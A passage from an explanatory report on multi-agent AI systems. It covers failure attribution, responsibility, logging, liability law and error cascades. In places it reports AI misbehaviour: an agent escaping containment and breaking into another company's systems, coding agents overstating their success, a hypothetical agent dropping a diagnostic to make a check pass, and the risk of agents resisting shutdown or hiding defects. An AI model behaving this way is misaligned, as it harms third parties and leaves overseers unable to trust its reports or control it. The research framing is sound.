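But injected errors also seem to differ in kind from natural ones. Duan and colleagues report that always choosing the last step as the source of the failure is correct for 49% of the text runs in Who&When Pro but only 2% of those in TraceElephant. The main difficulty with natural errors is that their later consequences hide them. About half of the injected cases lack this difficulty because the error is at the last step.

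Injected errors may also leave traces in the wording. RecordRoute compares the frequency of words and short strings of letters without analysing the meaning of a step, yet it found 91% of the injected errors. It still found 87% when Duan and colleagues hid the content words, but on TraceElephant it found 27%.

The skill doesn't carry over well to unfamiliar systems either. Duan and colleagues trained RecordRoute on seven of the eight agent frameworks in Who&When Pro and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each framework. It found 49% of the errors overall, and always blaming the last step did equally well. A score above 90% on injected errors is therefore weak evidence that a method could trace a real failed purchase, especially across companies that built their agents differently.

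### When there is no single culprit

Sometimes no agent is at fault. If the manager orders a bearing that no longer exists, the purchase will fail even if every agent does its job properly. *Verifying the Verifiers* describes a study on software tasks in which people labelled whether the agent or the task was at fault. Their agreement was 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. An automatic judge that could run the code reached 0.83 agreement with people, though weaker models attributed failures to the task too often. Both figures are much better than those for finding the step that caused a failure, so it makes sense to check whether the task was at fault before looking for a responsible agent.

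In other cases, a failure results from several errors combined. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (Yeh, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that methods based on correcting one step cannot capture such failures. Suppose the search agent orders the wrong bearings and the payment agent pays the wrong account. The purchase still fails if only one of these errors is corrected, so by the definition above this run has no decisive error.

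Experts also disagree about which steps were errors. For *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Tanjim et al., 2026), three specialists independently marked every step they considered faulty in 289 failed runs. Of the steps marked by at least one specialist, 16% were marked by all three, 28% by two and 56% by only one. Some of the disagreement came from different ideas of how the agents should have approached the task. For example, one expert might expect an agent to search the web first, while another would accept an attempt to solve the task with code.

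The experts could mark as many steps as they liked, so these figures overstate how much they would disagree about which single error mattered most. Chen and colleagues' annotators, who had to choose one step under an explicit rule, reached an initial agreement of 0.64 for the step and 0.72 for the agent, where 1 is perfect. A clear rule probably helps, but it does not remove the ambiguity. Some of the answers marked wrong for a method that scored 47% may therefore be steps that a reasonable expert would accept.

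Therefore, In and colleagues rank steps by how many experts marked them, and judge a model by how closely its ranking matches the experts'. Combining answers from different companies' models gave better rankings than asking one model several times. Using this approach, the manufacturer would investigate steps that several models flag before steps that only one flags.

A graded measure can handle cases where the search for one culprit fails. In 2004, the computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern defined an agent's degree of responsibility for an outcome as

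1 / (k + 1),

where k is the smallest number of other changes that would make this agent's choice decisive. If no such changes exist, the degree is zero.

Their standard example is a majority vote among 11 people. If the result is 11–0, five other voters would have to switch sides, making it 6–5, before any one remaining voter could reverse the result by switching. So k is 5 and each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. If the result is 6–5, any of the six winning voters could have reversed it alone, so for each of them k is 0 and the degree is 1.

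In the open-bearings case, each of the three agents could have saved the order without any other change, so each has a degree of 1. The decisive-error rule would identify only the search agent. When the wrong part and the wrong account both spoil the purchase, neither error is decisive until the other is corrected, so each of the two agents has a degree of 1/2.

The measure also shows how responsibility becomes diluted in large groups. If 101 agents vote unanimously to approve a bad supplier, each has a degree of responsibility of only 1/51. But if one of them has a veto, it could have blocked the supplier alone, so its degree is 1 regardless of how many others voted. Giving a specific agent or person a veto is therefore one way to keep responsibility clear as a group grows.

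Degrees of responsibility do not add up to 1 (in the 6–5 vote they add up to 6), so they cannot be used directly to divide a bill. They also depend on assumptions about what would have happened otherwise, and they ignore what an agent could have known. Legal and moral responsibility depend on more than this causal measure.

### How much to record

Full logs expose sensitive information. The inputs that help most with attribution may include rival suppliers' quotes, customers' personal data, a firm's instructions to its agents and the names of its subcontractors. The sourcing company has good reason not to show all this to the manufacturer.

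Chen and colleagues' tests give a rough idea of how much secrecy hinders tracing. Hiding only the inputs reduced accuracy in identifying the responsible agent from 66% to 56%, and in identifying the step from 30% to 19%. A manufacturer that only wants to know which company's agent to question may manage with a less detailed log, but whoever has to repair that agent needs the inputs.

One compromise is for each company to keep its own full log and give its partners a hash of each entry when it is made. In a dispute, the company can show the relevant entries to an auditor, who can check them against the hashes. This reveals later edits, but not whether an entry was originally accurate or complete. Deleting logs early protects privacy, but if the bearings wear out after six months and the companies delete their logs after three, nobody can trace the failure. The hashes would not help, because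 nobody can reconstruct the original entries from them.

Storage is a smaller problem. A run in LongRCA has about 52,000 tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process. At roughly four characters per token, a million such runs would need about 200 gigabytes. Storing every agent's full input at every step would take far more space because the same messages recur across inputs, but a log can store each message once and refer back to it.

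Analysing records can cost much more than storing them. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a method that examines LongRCA runs one step at a time used 950,000 tokens per run and found the exact step in 7.6% of them. CoLFA used about 22,000 tokens per run and found it in 21.8%, because it selects related steps and shortens repeated text. Companies should therefore keep detailed records where secrecy allows, but analyse them selectively.

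In the bearings example, keeping full records only for steps that spend money would preserve the order at step 5 but lose the search agent's request at step 2, where the mistake began.

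## Which people and organisations answer for the harm

A complete record can show that a failed purchase began when the search agent left out the word "sealed". Whether the sourcing company is accountable and should pay for the wrong bearings also depends on each company's duties, since the manufacturer's own agents could have caught the mistake.

A detailed record of an agent's actions does not determine how much of the cost of an intrusion each company involved should bear. DeBardeleben's *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) describes a case from July 2026, citing accounts that both companies had published. OpenAI was testing an agent's hacking skills when the agent escaped its test environment through a previously unknown vulnerability and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face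 later reconstructed about 17,600 actions over several days. No person directed each step, but OpenAI had told the agent to pursue advanced exploitation, had reduced its tendency to refuse such work, and relied on containment that failed. The agent also took advantage of ordinary weaknesses in the infrastructure it reached.

### Many hands and the responsibility gap

The political theorist Dennis Thompson described the problem of many hands in 1980. So many officials contribute to a government decision that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for the result. Blaming the person at the top may punish someone who knew nothing about the decision, while blaming the whole department leaves no individual with much responsibility. Thompson wanted to judge each official by what they contributed, what they knew and what they were free to do.

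When agents act in a chain, people outside the department also contribute to the harm. One overpayment may involve the manager who set a spending limit, the engineers who built the supplier's sales agent, a product team at the payment company and the developer of the underlying model. Each may have acted reasonably, and most have never heard of one another.

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias described the responsibility gap. Makers and operators normally answer for a machine only if they could have known and controlled what it would do. If a machine learns while in use, they can't predict its behaviour, so Matthias argued that it would be unfair to blame them. Blaming the machine makes no sense either, so nobody is left to answer for the harm.

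The usual reply is that people chose to build and deploy the system, and often profit from it. Medsker and Virmani point out in *The accountability vacuum* (2026) that when an agent deletes a company's live database, people defined its permissions, designed its training and authorised its use. They can be held responsible without having predicted the particular error. If a payment agent misreads one invoice in 1,000 and the company processes 50,000 a year, the company should expect about 50 errors a year, even though it can't say which invoices they will affect.

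This is a strong argument for making the company pay but a weaker one for blaming anyone, because a company can take a sensible risk and be unlucky. Legal systems have long treated payment and blame separately. An employer, for example, typically pays for harm that an employee causes at work, even if the employer did nothing wrong.

The reply does not solve the problem of many hands, though, because at least four companies in the purchasing chain deploy an agent and profit from it. Responsibility may also fall on the wrong person. Medsker and Virmani warn that the reliability of "autonomous" systems often rests on the hidden work of people such as junior operators, who may then be exposed to liability. A clerk who has to approve 300 payments an hour has 12 seconds for each, so naming that clerk as the accountable person would not prevent many errors.

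### An agent has no future to lose

Companies delegate work to employees whose behaviour they can't fully predict. DeBardeleben, a researcher at Los Alamos National Laboratory, argues that this works partly because employees have a future at stake. Someone who misuses authority may lose their job, professional standing or even liberty, and knows this before acting. An AI agent has none of these things to lose. Engineers can retrain it, restrict it or shut it down afterwards, but this repairs the agent rather than punishing it. The people and organisations around the agent bear the consequences, even though the agent chose the action. DeBardeleben calls this mismatch accountability asymmetry.

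Suppose an agent is told to get a failed physics simulation to finish. It could do this by loosening a numerical tolerance or by dropping the diagnostic that reveals the problem. A scientist who knowingly did either would risk their reputation, but the agent has no reputation to protect.

One objection is that nobody expects an autopilot to fear punishment. Companies answer for autopilots, and perhaps they should simply answer for their agents too. DeBardeleben partly agrees, but points out that liability comes after the harm. To prevent harm, the company has to turn that liability into limits, reviews and logs before the agent acts. DeBardeleben's main proposal is therefore that the process that proposes an action should never be its only reviewer.

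The paper contains no measurements, and the contrast between agents and people is less sharp than it first appears. Fear of consequences also gives people a reason to hide their mistakes. An agent without a career lacks that reason, although the coding agents that Yang and colleagues studied often overstated their success anyway. Error rates matter more than motives. If a payment agent makes fewer bad payments than a clerk who fears dismissal, the agent's lack of fear is a weak reason to prefer the clerk. That lack of fear probably matters most in situations that training and testing didn't cover, where a worried person might have stopped to ask.

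Agents can also respond to penalties that are part of their task. In the experiment by Arghal and colleagues, a model that earned fees for being hired exaggerated its confidence, so a stated fine for false reports might make it more careful. DeBardeleben warns against going further and giving agents a strong interest in their own survival. Such agents might resist shutdown or conceal defects to keep their authority.

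### What deposits, insurance and exclusion can do

Penalties are more promising when they reach the company behind the agent because the company, unlike the agent, has a future. Their effect depends on how much of the loss the company expects to bear. Suppose a serious error by a payment agent would cost customers $1 million, and a safeguard costing the payment company $6,000 a year would reduce the yearly chance of that error from 2% to 1%. The safeguard would prevent an average of $10,000 in losses a year, so it is worth having. But a company that considers only its own costs will not always install it.

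| What an error costs the payment company | Average yearly saving from the safeguard | Worth $6,000 to the company? |
|---|---|---|
| The full $1 million | $10,000 | Yes |
| The full $1 million, but customers manage to prove their claim only half the time | $5,000 | No |
| $400,000, because the company owns nothing more | $4,000 | No |
| Nothing, because an insurer pays and charges the same premium either way | $0 | No |
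| Nothing, but the insurer takes $10,000 off the premium for companies with the safeguard | $10,000 | Yes |
| Exclusion from a platform where it expects $700,000 of future profit | $7,000 | Yes |

A deposit helps when a company could otherwise disappear without paying. Here the safeguard pays for itself only if the company has more than $600,000 at stake, so a small deposit would change little. A company that owns only $400,000 could not afford a large enough one.

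Insurance solves that problem, because the insurer can pay the full $1 million. But it can make the company careless unless the premium depends on the company's safeguards. To set such a premium, the insurer must know how often agents fail with and without each safeguard, and there is still little public data on that.

A platform can exclude a person or company immediately, without going to court. But exclusion does not compensate anyone, and it has little effect on a company that is about to close or can return under a new name. That is one reason to bind agents' identifiers to a responsible person or company.

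All three measures work through the people who decide how to build and limit the agent. They could largely substitute for the fear of dismissal that restrains employees, but only if the people making these decisions can foresee the kind of error in question.

### A misstated price

Suppose the purchasing agent accepts an offer of $3.60 a bearing, or $37,800 for 10,500. The supplier's sales agent then issues invoice 381 at $4.00 each, or $42,000. The payment agent has permission to pay that invoice up to $42,000, so it pays, and the manufacturer loses $4,200.

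The claim against the supplier is the simplest. The supplier received $4,200 that nobody owed it, and the manufacturer can usually ask for the money back without proving that anyone was careless. Blaming the sales agent is unlikely to help the supplier. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's suggestion that its website chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and ordered the airline to compensate a passenger whom the chatbot had misinformed about a discount.

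If the supplier refuses to pay or goes bankrupt, the manufacturer has to look elsewhere.

| Party | Reason it might bear the loss | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier (counterparty) | Its agent issued the wrong invoice, and it has the money | It may be insolvent or hard to find |
| Payment company (deployer of the payment agent) | Its agent paid an invoice that did not match the order | Its contract may only require it to stay within the $42,000 limit |
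| Manufacturer (deployer of the purchasing agent) | It allowed a limit $4,200 above the agreed price | It is the victim, and it relied on others to invoice and pay correctly |
| Marketplace (platform) | It admitted the supplier and could have held the payment until someone compared the invoice with the order | Its terms may exclude responsibility for deals between members |
| Developer of the sales agent's model | The model may be prone to such errors | It had no part in the deal, and the supplier chose the instructions, tools and checks |

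A contract that gives the payment company the order and makes the company responsible for mismatches would put the loss on a party that can easily prevent it by comparing two totals. The case against the developer is stronger if the same model misstates prices for thousands of suppliers, because the developer might be able to see a pattern that each supplier, seeing only its own few errors, would miss.

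A price can also be wrong in the buyer's favour. If the sales agent offers the bearings at $0.36 and the purchasing agent accepts, the supplier will want to cancel. Singapore's Court of Appeal decided a similar dispute in 2020. After a fault on the cryptocurrency exchange Quoine, a trader's software sold at about 250 times the market price. Quoine reversed the trades, and the court held that this broke its contract with the trader. To decide whether the trader had knowingly exploited a mistake, the court looked at what the programmer knew when writing the software. That test is harder to apply to an AI agent, which may set a price that no programmer had in mind.

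Sometimes the counterparty has done nothing wrong. Reid and colleagues imagine a buyer who authorises an agent to spend up to $20,000 on servers, then corrects the limit to $10,000 during negotiations. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit. The seller had no way of knowing this, and the buyer's practical recourse is the marketplace's dispute process. Reid and colleagues suggest that agents confirm their authority immediately before committing, and that marketplaces add a cooling-off period.

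### The law in December 2026

The European Union's AI Act mainly imposes duties on companies and does not give victims a general right to compensation. It covers providers, which put AI systems on the market, deployers, which use them, and importers and distributors. Many of its strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. According to the law firm Cooley, an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 extended the deadlines for these duties. Leaseurope, which represents leasing companies, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products.

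Article 25 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, requires the provider of a high-risk system to agree in writing with its suppliers of AI components on the information and technical access it needs. This helps when one company builds a product from other companies' parts. It does not settle who answers for harm when two independent companies' agents trade with each other, and buying bearings is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

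The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the revised Product Liability Directive, gives injured people more protection. Software counts as a product, and the provider of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. A manufacturer is liable for harm from a defective product even if it was not at fault. If it designed a product that can develop unexpected behaviour, it remains liable for harm that behaviour causes, which closes much of Matthias's gap for the injuries the directive covers. Any assessment of a product's safety should also consider the foreseeable effects of other products on it, which could matter for agents that influence one another.

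According to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*, member states have until 9 December 2026 to write these rules into national law. The rules apply only to products that reach the market after that date, as the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* explains.

The directive provides compensation only to natural persons and excludes pure economic loss and property used exclusively for work, so the manufacturer can't use it to recover the $4,200. But suppose the open bearings from the earlier example went into an electric bicycle, filled with dust and seized, throwing off the rider. The rider would have to show that the bicycle was defective and caused the injury, but not which agent had dropped the word "sealed". If several companies are liable for the same injury, the rider can claim the full amount from any of them. This largely solves the problem of many hands for the rider,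 but leaves the companies to divide the cost among themselves.

A proposed companion law, the AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier to prove claims based on fault. The EU has withdrawn it, as Medsker and Virmani note, so disputes between businesses depend mostly on contracts and national law.

California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, introduced as AB 316, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law firm Baker Botts reports that the rule took effect on 1 January 2026. Defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability. They can also present evidence that someone else was at fault, according to AGORA, a database of AI laws. Each company in a chain can therefore still blame the next one, but not the agent. The section doesn't create a new right to sue or a formula for dividing damages.

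Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) has guidance specifically for agents, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), which recommends practices but is not a law. Under it, organisations that deploy agents remain accountable for what the agents do. They should assign duties to particular teams and use contracts to settle what outside parties, such as model developers and tool providers, are each responsible for. If a contract leaves gaps, the deployer should reconsider whether the risk is acceptable.

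IMDA also advises that an agent's authority should generally be non-transferable. Read strictly, this would rule out many delegation chains, including the one in the purchasing example. IMDA acknowledges that outcomes are harder to anticipate when agents cross organisational boundaries, because a company may be unable to inspect the other organisation's system. But the framework has no rule for who pays when a contract doesn't cover the harm, or when the agents' owners have no contract with each other.

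### Who can act at each tier

Legal duties achieve little if the responsible party has no means to act. Reid and colleagues therefore identify who can apply each control at each of three governance tiers. The tiers range from one organisation in charge of every agent to no common authority.

| Tier | Who can act | Examples of what they can do | What remains difficult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular | The deploying organisation | Log every step, give each agent a named owner, cap the workload of human reviewers | Testing the whole system, since accepted methods do not yet exist |
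| Federated | Each organisation for its own agents, and the members or platform that set the shared rules | Agree on what "place order" means, keep a tamper-evident log, delay transactions before they clear, allocate liability in advance | Seeing inside other organisations' agents, or testing the whole system without their cooperation |
| Open | Each organisation for its own agents, and voluntary providers of public infrastructure | Limit dealings with unknown agents, adopt voluntary credentials, sign tools so that others can verify their origin | Reaching agents whose owners have not joined any scheme |

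Even under singular governance, a company may be able to identify the faulty agent but not who answers for it. Reid and colleagues call this a failure of principal attribution. It happens when several people share the account an agent uses, when an agent serves many people without recording whose request it is carrying out, or when the company's identity system doesn't link agents to their owners. Existing technology can fix all three problems.

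Under federated governance, the shared rules could have prevented the $4,200 overpayment. If payments took a day to clear and both agents had to confirm the terms in a standard format, someone could have noticed that $3.60 had become $4.00. The platform or the members have to set such rules in advance, because one company can't impose them on the others after a dispute has begun.

Some risks are currently nobody's responsibility. No organisation can issue and revoke identities for every agent on the open internet, and no single operator can halt a failure that spreads across many platforms. Companies also have little reason to publish what they discover internally about agent failures, so others can't learn from those failures.

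Harm can also result from many actions that are each reasonable. If thousands of shopping agents switch to the same energy company in an hour, its price may jump, and they may all switch again. Customers could lose money with no obvious defendant, because no agent made a decisive error. An agent may also keep running after its principal is gone, for instance if a company dissolves but its agent still has prepaid computing time. Reid and colleagues leave both problems to lawmakers and legal scholars.

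One option is a compensation fund financed by everyone who deploys agents, similar to the funds that many countries use to pay victims of uninsured drivers. It could compensate people when there is nobody to sue, but it would give each contributor little reason to be more careful.

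## How one error spreads and becomes consensus

An error usually does less harm if it stays with the agent that made it. The invented list of 93 contacts wasted days of work because four agents treated one another's beliefs as evidence. Economists described a similar process among people long before language models existed, and showed that it can happen even when everyone reasons carefully.

### Two early choices can be enough

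In an information cascade, an agent makes the same choice whatever its own evidence shows, because the choices it has seen others make outweigh that evidence. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) showed how quickly this can happen.

Suppose several manufacturers' purchasing agents decide one after another whether to accept a new bearing supplier, which is as likely to be good as bad. Each agent tests a sample, and each test is right 70% of the time. The agents can see earlier decisions but not the test results behind them.

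- Agent 1 follows its test, which is positive, and accepts.
- Agent 2 can infer that agent 1's test was positive. If its own test is positive, it accepts. If its own test is negative, the two cancel out and it tosses a coin. Suppose it accepts.
- Agent 3's test is negative. This cancels agent 1's positive test and leaves only agent 2's decision to go on. Agent 2 would accept a good supplier 85% of the time (70% from positive tests and 15% from coin tosses) and a bad one 65% of the time. The odds that the supplier is good are therefore 85 to 65, or about 57%, so agent 3 accepts against its own evidence.

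Agent 3 would have accepted no matter what its test showed, so agent 4 learns nothing from its decision. That leaves agent 4 in the same position as agent 3, so it also accepts, and so does every agent after it. With these tests, the first two decisions have a 79% chance of matching and starting a cascade.

If p is the accuracy of each test, a long queue settles on the right choice with probability

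p(p + 1) / (2(1 − p + p²)).

| Accuracy of each test | Chance that a long queue settles on the right choice | Chance that the majority of 11 pooled tests is right |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 63% | 75% |
| 70% | 75% | 92% |
| 80% | 86% | 99% |
| 90% | 94% | 99.97% |

If each agent's test is right 70% of the time, seeing the other agents' conclusions raises accuracy only to 75%. A thousand more agents would not help, because their test results never become public. If 11 agents shared their results and followed the majority, they would be right 92% of the time. Agents can therefore avoid this kind of cascade by passing on their evidence along with their conclusions.

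The order of the evidence matters too. In their 2021 survey *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, Bikhchandani and colleagues note that two positive tests followed by two negative ones lead everyone to accept, while the same tests in reverse order lead everyone to reject. An expert who goes first can make matters worse. If agent 1's test is even slightly more accurate than the others, agent 2 defers to it immediately and the whole queue relies on a single test. Some courts, including those of the US Navy, have judges vote in reverse order of seniority to limit this effect. A panel of agents could do the same, or have every agent commit to an answer before it sees the others'.

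Cascades among such careful agents are fragile. The agents all know that the crowd's choice rests on very little evidence, so one published test result can be enough to make the next agent go back to using its own test.

### How readily language models follow one another

Language models seem to follow early choices more than people do, and to recover less reliably. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) adapted an experiment in which people downloaded unfamiliar songs. Each agent saw 48 titles, picked four, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. For each of 13 models, 16 separate groups of 720 agents also saw how often earlier agents had recommended each song, and one group of 1,440 did not.

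When the counts appeared beside randomly ordered titles, recommendations differed from the independent ones about nine times as much as people's downloads had in the original experiment. When songs were ranked by popularity, recommendations differed about four times as much. For all 13 models, the choices of the first 30 agents under this ranking predicted a song's later success better than its independent appeal did.

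People's early mistakes tended to fade. In 15 of the 16 human groups, the songs' popularity moved closer to their independent appeal in the second half of the experiment. Among the models, the average change with the popularity ranking was close to zero.

More capable models differed less from the human level, and GPT-5 came close to it when the list showed popular songs first. Newer models may herd less on simple tasks like this one. The comparison with people is rough, because the human participants listened to different songs and could sample as many as they liked. Taste in songs also has no right answer, so the experiment measured how much agents follow each other but not how often they adopt falsehoods.

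The models may have recovered less because they count followers' choices as independent evidence. If four agents each accept a supplier after an independent test with 70% accuracy, the probability that the supplier is good is about 97%. If three of them copied the first, it is still 70%. An agent that can't tell these cases apart becomes more confident with every repetition, which makes the error much harder to correct than in the economists' model. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) describes the same mechanism for claims that an agent has invented.

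In the *Herd Behavior* (2025) experiments, agents switched to a peer's answer most often when they were unsure of their own and the peer seemed confident. Reid and colleagues treat this conformity bias and monoculture as separate routes to false consensus.

### A model of how a false claim spreads

Agents that work together usually exchange messages over several rounds, so a claim can come back to the agent that started it. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, model this much as epidemiologists model an infection. In each round, an agent adopts a false claim from a neighbour that holds it with probability β, and an agent that holds the claim drops it with probability δ. If s_i(t) is the probability that agent i holds the claim in round t, then

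s_i(t+1) = (1 − δ) × s_i(t) + (1 − s_i(t)) × [1 − Π_j (1 − β × s_j(t))],

where the product runs over every agent j that agent i hears. The first term is the chance that the agent already held the claim and kept it. The second is the chance that it did not hold the claim and at least one neighbour convinced it.

While few agents hold the claim, the formula becomes much simpler. The factor 1 − s_i(t) is close to 1, and the chance that at least one neighbour succeeds is close to the sum of their separate chances. For example, two neighbours that each have a 10% chance of convincing an agent succeed 19% of the time, which is nearly 20%. So, approximately,

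s_i(t+1) ≈ (1 − δ) × s_i(t) + β × Σ_j s_j(t).

The sum depends on the topology, which is the pattern of who hears whom. Its effect comes down to one number, the network growth factor λ. To find it, give every agent a weight, then replace each weight with the sum of the weights of the agents it hears. If this multiplies every weight by the same number, that number is λ. (In mathematical terms, λ is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of who hears whom.)

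In a mesh of five agents, each agent hears the other four. If every agent has weight 1, the weights of the other four add up to 4, so λ = 4. In a star, a hub exchanges messages with four workers that do not hear each other. If the hub has weight 2 and each worker has weight 1, the weights heard add up to 4 for the hub and 2 for each worker. Each sum is twice the agent's own weight, so λ = 2.

In each round, a rare claim therefore grows by a factor of about 1 − δ + βλ. This is above 1 if

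βλ > δ.

Suppose agents adopt a neighbour's claim 20% of the time and drop a claim half the time.

| Topology (five agents) | λ | Growth per round at β = 0.2, δ = 0.5 | β above which a claim grows at δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mesh | 4 | 1.3 | 0.125 |
| Hub with four workers | 2 | 0.9 | 0.25 |

The same agents would spread the claim in the mesh and gradually lose it in the star. Even in the star, a claim that starts at the hub tends to spread before it fades. After one round, the hub still holds it with probability 0.5 and each of the four workers holds it with probability 0.2, for an average of 1.3 believers. If the claim starts at a worker, the average after one round is only 0.7.

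### A chain carries errors without growth

The criterion does not detect the risk of an error spreading down a one-way chain. Suppose five agents work in sequence and each receives input only from the one before it. The first agent receives input from no other agent, so its weight becomes zero after one step. The second agent's becomes zero after two, and after five steps all the weights are zero. So λ = 0, and βλ can never exceed δ.

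Yet if each of the four handovers passes on a false claim 90% of the time, the claim reaches the last agent 66% of the time (0.9⁴), even if the work goes down the chain only once. In Xie and colleagues' own test of a one-way chain, an average of 92% of agents held the planted text by the end. The criterion shows whether an error can keep reinforcing itself, but not how far it can travel. In a purchasing chain, how far it travels often matters more, because the last agent makes the payment.

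Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, offer a better tool for such workflows. They measure how strongly each agent passes on an error and add up the effect along every path from the source to the end. If W is the table of these effects for single handovers and the longest path has L handovers, the total depends on

I + W + W² + … + W^L.

The first term, the identity matrix I, represents the error where it starts. W covers paths with one handover, W² covers paths with two, and so on. The sum has a finite number of terms, so the method works even if errors would grow over an unlimited number of rounds.

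For instance, suppose a wrong quote from the search agent affects the purchasing agent directly with a strength of 0.5. It also affects the price-checking agent with a strength of 0.8, and half of that effect passes on to the purchasing agent. The total effect on the purchasing agent is 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.9. This is nearly twice the direct effect, because the purchasing agent also receives the error through the price-checking agent, where it looks like a second opinion.

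Yu and colleagues tested the method with three Qwen models and six kinds of workflow. They used local measurements to predict how sensitive each whole system would be to injected errors. The predicted rankings had an average correlation of 0.84 with the measured ones, compared with 0.47 for a regression that skipped the local steps. They predicted how much the final text would change, which is related to the chance of a wrong answer but not the same.

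Errors can also sustain themselves if the chain becomes a ring. When the last of the five agents reports back to the first, λ rises to 1, and the first agent may take its own mistake, reworded by the other four, as confirmation.

Even one such loop may be enough. Xie and colleagues fitted their model to small groups of agents and estimated δ at between 0 and 0.025, which means agents hardly ever dropped what they had picked up. At δ = 0.025, a ring is above the threshold if β is more than 0.025. The criterion then flags practically every system with a loop, so it is of little use for choosing between them.

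These fits are weak evidence about beliefs, though. The planted text was a meaningless codeword, and any agent that repeated it counted as infected. Each fit also had two adjustable parameters and covered only five rounds. When Xie and colleagues fitted the model to false claims in realistic tasks, it was typically off by about 17 percentage points.

### What happened to a planted error

Xie and colleagues also planted a false notice in six popular frameworks for building multi-agent systems. The notice, about a data source moving, was plausible but outdated. They put it in the first agent's instructions and counted how many of the three or four agents came to rely on it.

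| Framework | Topology | Agents that relied on the notice at the end |
|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT | Chain | 100% |
| LangChain | Chain | 89.2% |
| LangGraph | Star | 100% |
| CrewAI | Star | 100% |
| AutoGen | Mesh | 100% |
| CAMEL | Mesh | 100% |

How quickly the notice spread, and by what route, depended on the topology. In chains it moved one agent at a time, in stars it reached the workers once the hub had adopted it, and in meshes it reached every agent within about three steps. The groups included agents assigned to review the work, but they did not reliably stop the spread.

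In most combinations of framework and task, an undisguised false claim inserted into a message almost never reached the final result. The main exception was MetaGPT on multi-step mathematics problems, where it did so in 47% of runs. Deliberately disguised claims reached the final result far more often.

The planted notice was therefore close to a worst case. Agents have good reason to trust their own instructions, and nothing in the notice looked wrong. The contrast also suggests that β depends heavily on where a claim comes from and how it looks, and so isn't fixed for a given agent. An outdated price list in the purchasing agent's instructions is probably more dangerous than an odd remark from a sales agent.

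How far an error spread also depended on where it started. In LangGraph, an error that started at the hub spread to 100%, while one that started at a worker reached only 9.7%, a difference of about ten times. In CrewAI, the figures were 100% and 15.9%, a difference of about six times. In the spread model, an error that starts at a hub with three workers should have only about 1.7 times the early effect of one that starts at a worker. The likely explanation is that hubs filter what workers report, while workers mostly accept what the hub tells them, a difference the model leaves out by using the same β for every link.

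Late corrections also faced more accumulated error. When Xie and colleagues intervened at step 2, the group had produced one round of work based on the false claim, compared with 2.9 rounds at step 4 and 3.9 at step 6. These figures measure how much there was to correct, not whether the correction worked, and they would rise with time in almost any system. The increase still matters because a correction at step 6 has to deal with plans, code and test criteria that all fit the false claim and one another.

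*Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) questions whether topology has much effect on the end result. It reports 73,080 controlled exchanges with eight models, as well as simulations with up to 10,000 agents. A standard measure of network connectivity did not explain the outcome. For four of the eight models, populations of agents confidently adopted false claims.

That measure is not λ, so the result does not directly refute the criterion. The paper also fits the results above better than its title suggests, because chains, stars and meshes all ended at or near 100%. If agents rarely drop a false claim, it will eventually spread throughout almost any connected network, and topology mostly determines how much time there is to intervene.

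Cutting links between agents to limit the spread of errors also removes routes for corrections and second opinions. *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (2026) examines when a network of a given size can have enough links to be reliable but few enough to stay below the threshold where errors grow.

### What the figures 17.2 and 4.4 measure

A hub can also catch errors. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports error amplification of 17.2 times for independent agents and 4.4 times for agents under a central coordinator, which looks like strong evidence for this.

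The current version of the paper defines the factor of 17 as the extra computational work that coordination failures cause, which Kim and colleagues estimate from the text in the agents' logs. It doesn't mean that one mistake by an independent agent turns into 17. The independent agents exchanged no messages, so the factor can't measure errors passing between them. A final step just joined their answers together.

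The paper's success rates show the difference in results more clearly. They are averages over 260 combinations of model, architecture and benchmark, and Kim and colleagues gave single agents and groups the same computing budget.

| Architecture | Success rate | Failure rate relative to a single agent | Quoted amplification factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Independent agents | 37.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 |
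| Central coordinator | 46.3% | 1.01 | 4.4 |
| Debate among all agents | 47.7% | 0.98 | 7.8 |
| Coordinator plus direct exchange | 45.2% | 1.03 | 5.1 |

Independent agents failed about 18% more often than a single agent, and a central coordinator brought failures back to roughly the single-agent level. The quoted factor also did not predict success by itself once Kim and colleagues controlled for each system's other features. The figures 17.2 and 4.4 therefore should not serve as estimates of β, λ or the number of agents that one error reaches.

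The study supports the idea that coordinators catch some kinds of mistake. Agents left out important context in 8.3% of cases with a coordinator and 24.1% without one, and contradicted themselves in 9.1% of cases with a coordinator and 16.8% without. This is consistent with how little workers' errors spread in LangGraph and CrewAI. A coordinator that checks its workers protects the group from their mistakes, but no other agent checks the coordinator's own work.

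### Tracking where a claim came from

Xie and colleagues propose a remedy that doesn't change which agents communicate with each other. A separate layer of software intercepts every message between agents and splits it into claims. It compares each claim with a lineage graph, a record of which claims the group has confirmed, where each one came from and what it depends on.

Suppose the search agent reports that a supplier's bearings are sealed, cost $2.90 each and will arrive by the 20th. The group has already confirmed a written quote for open bearings at $2.90. The layer would sort the claims as follows:

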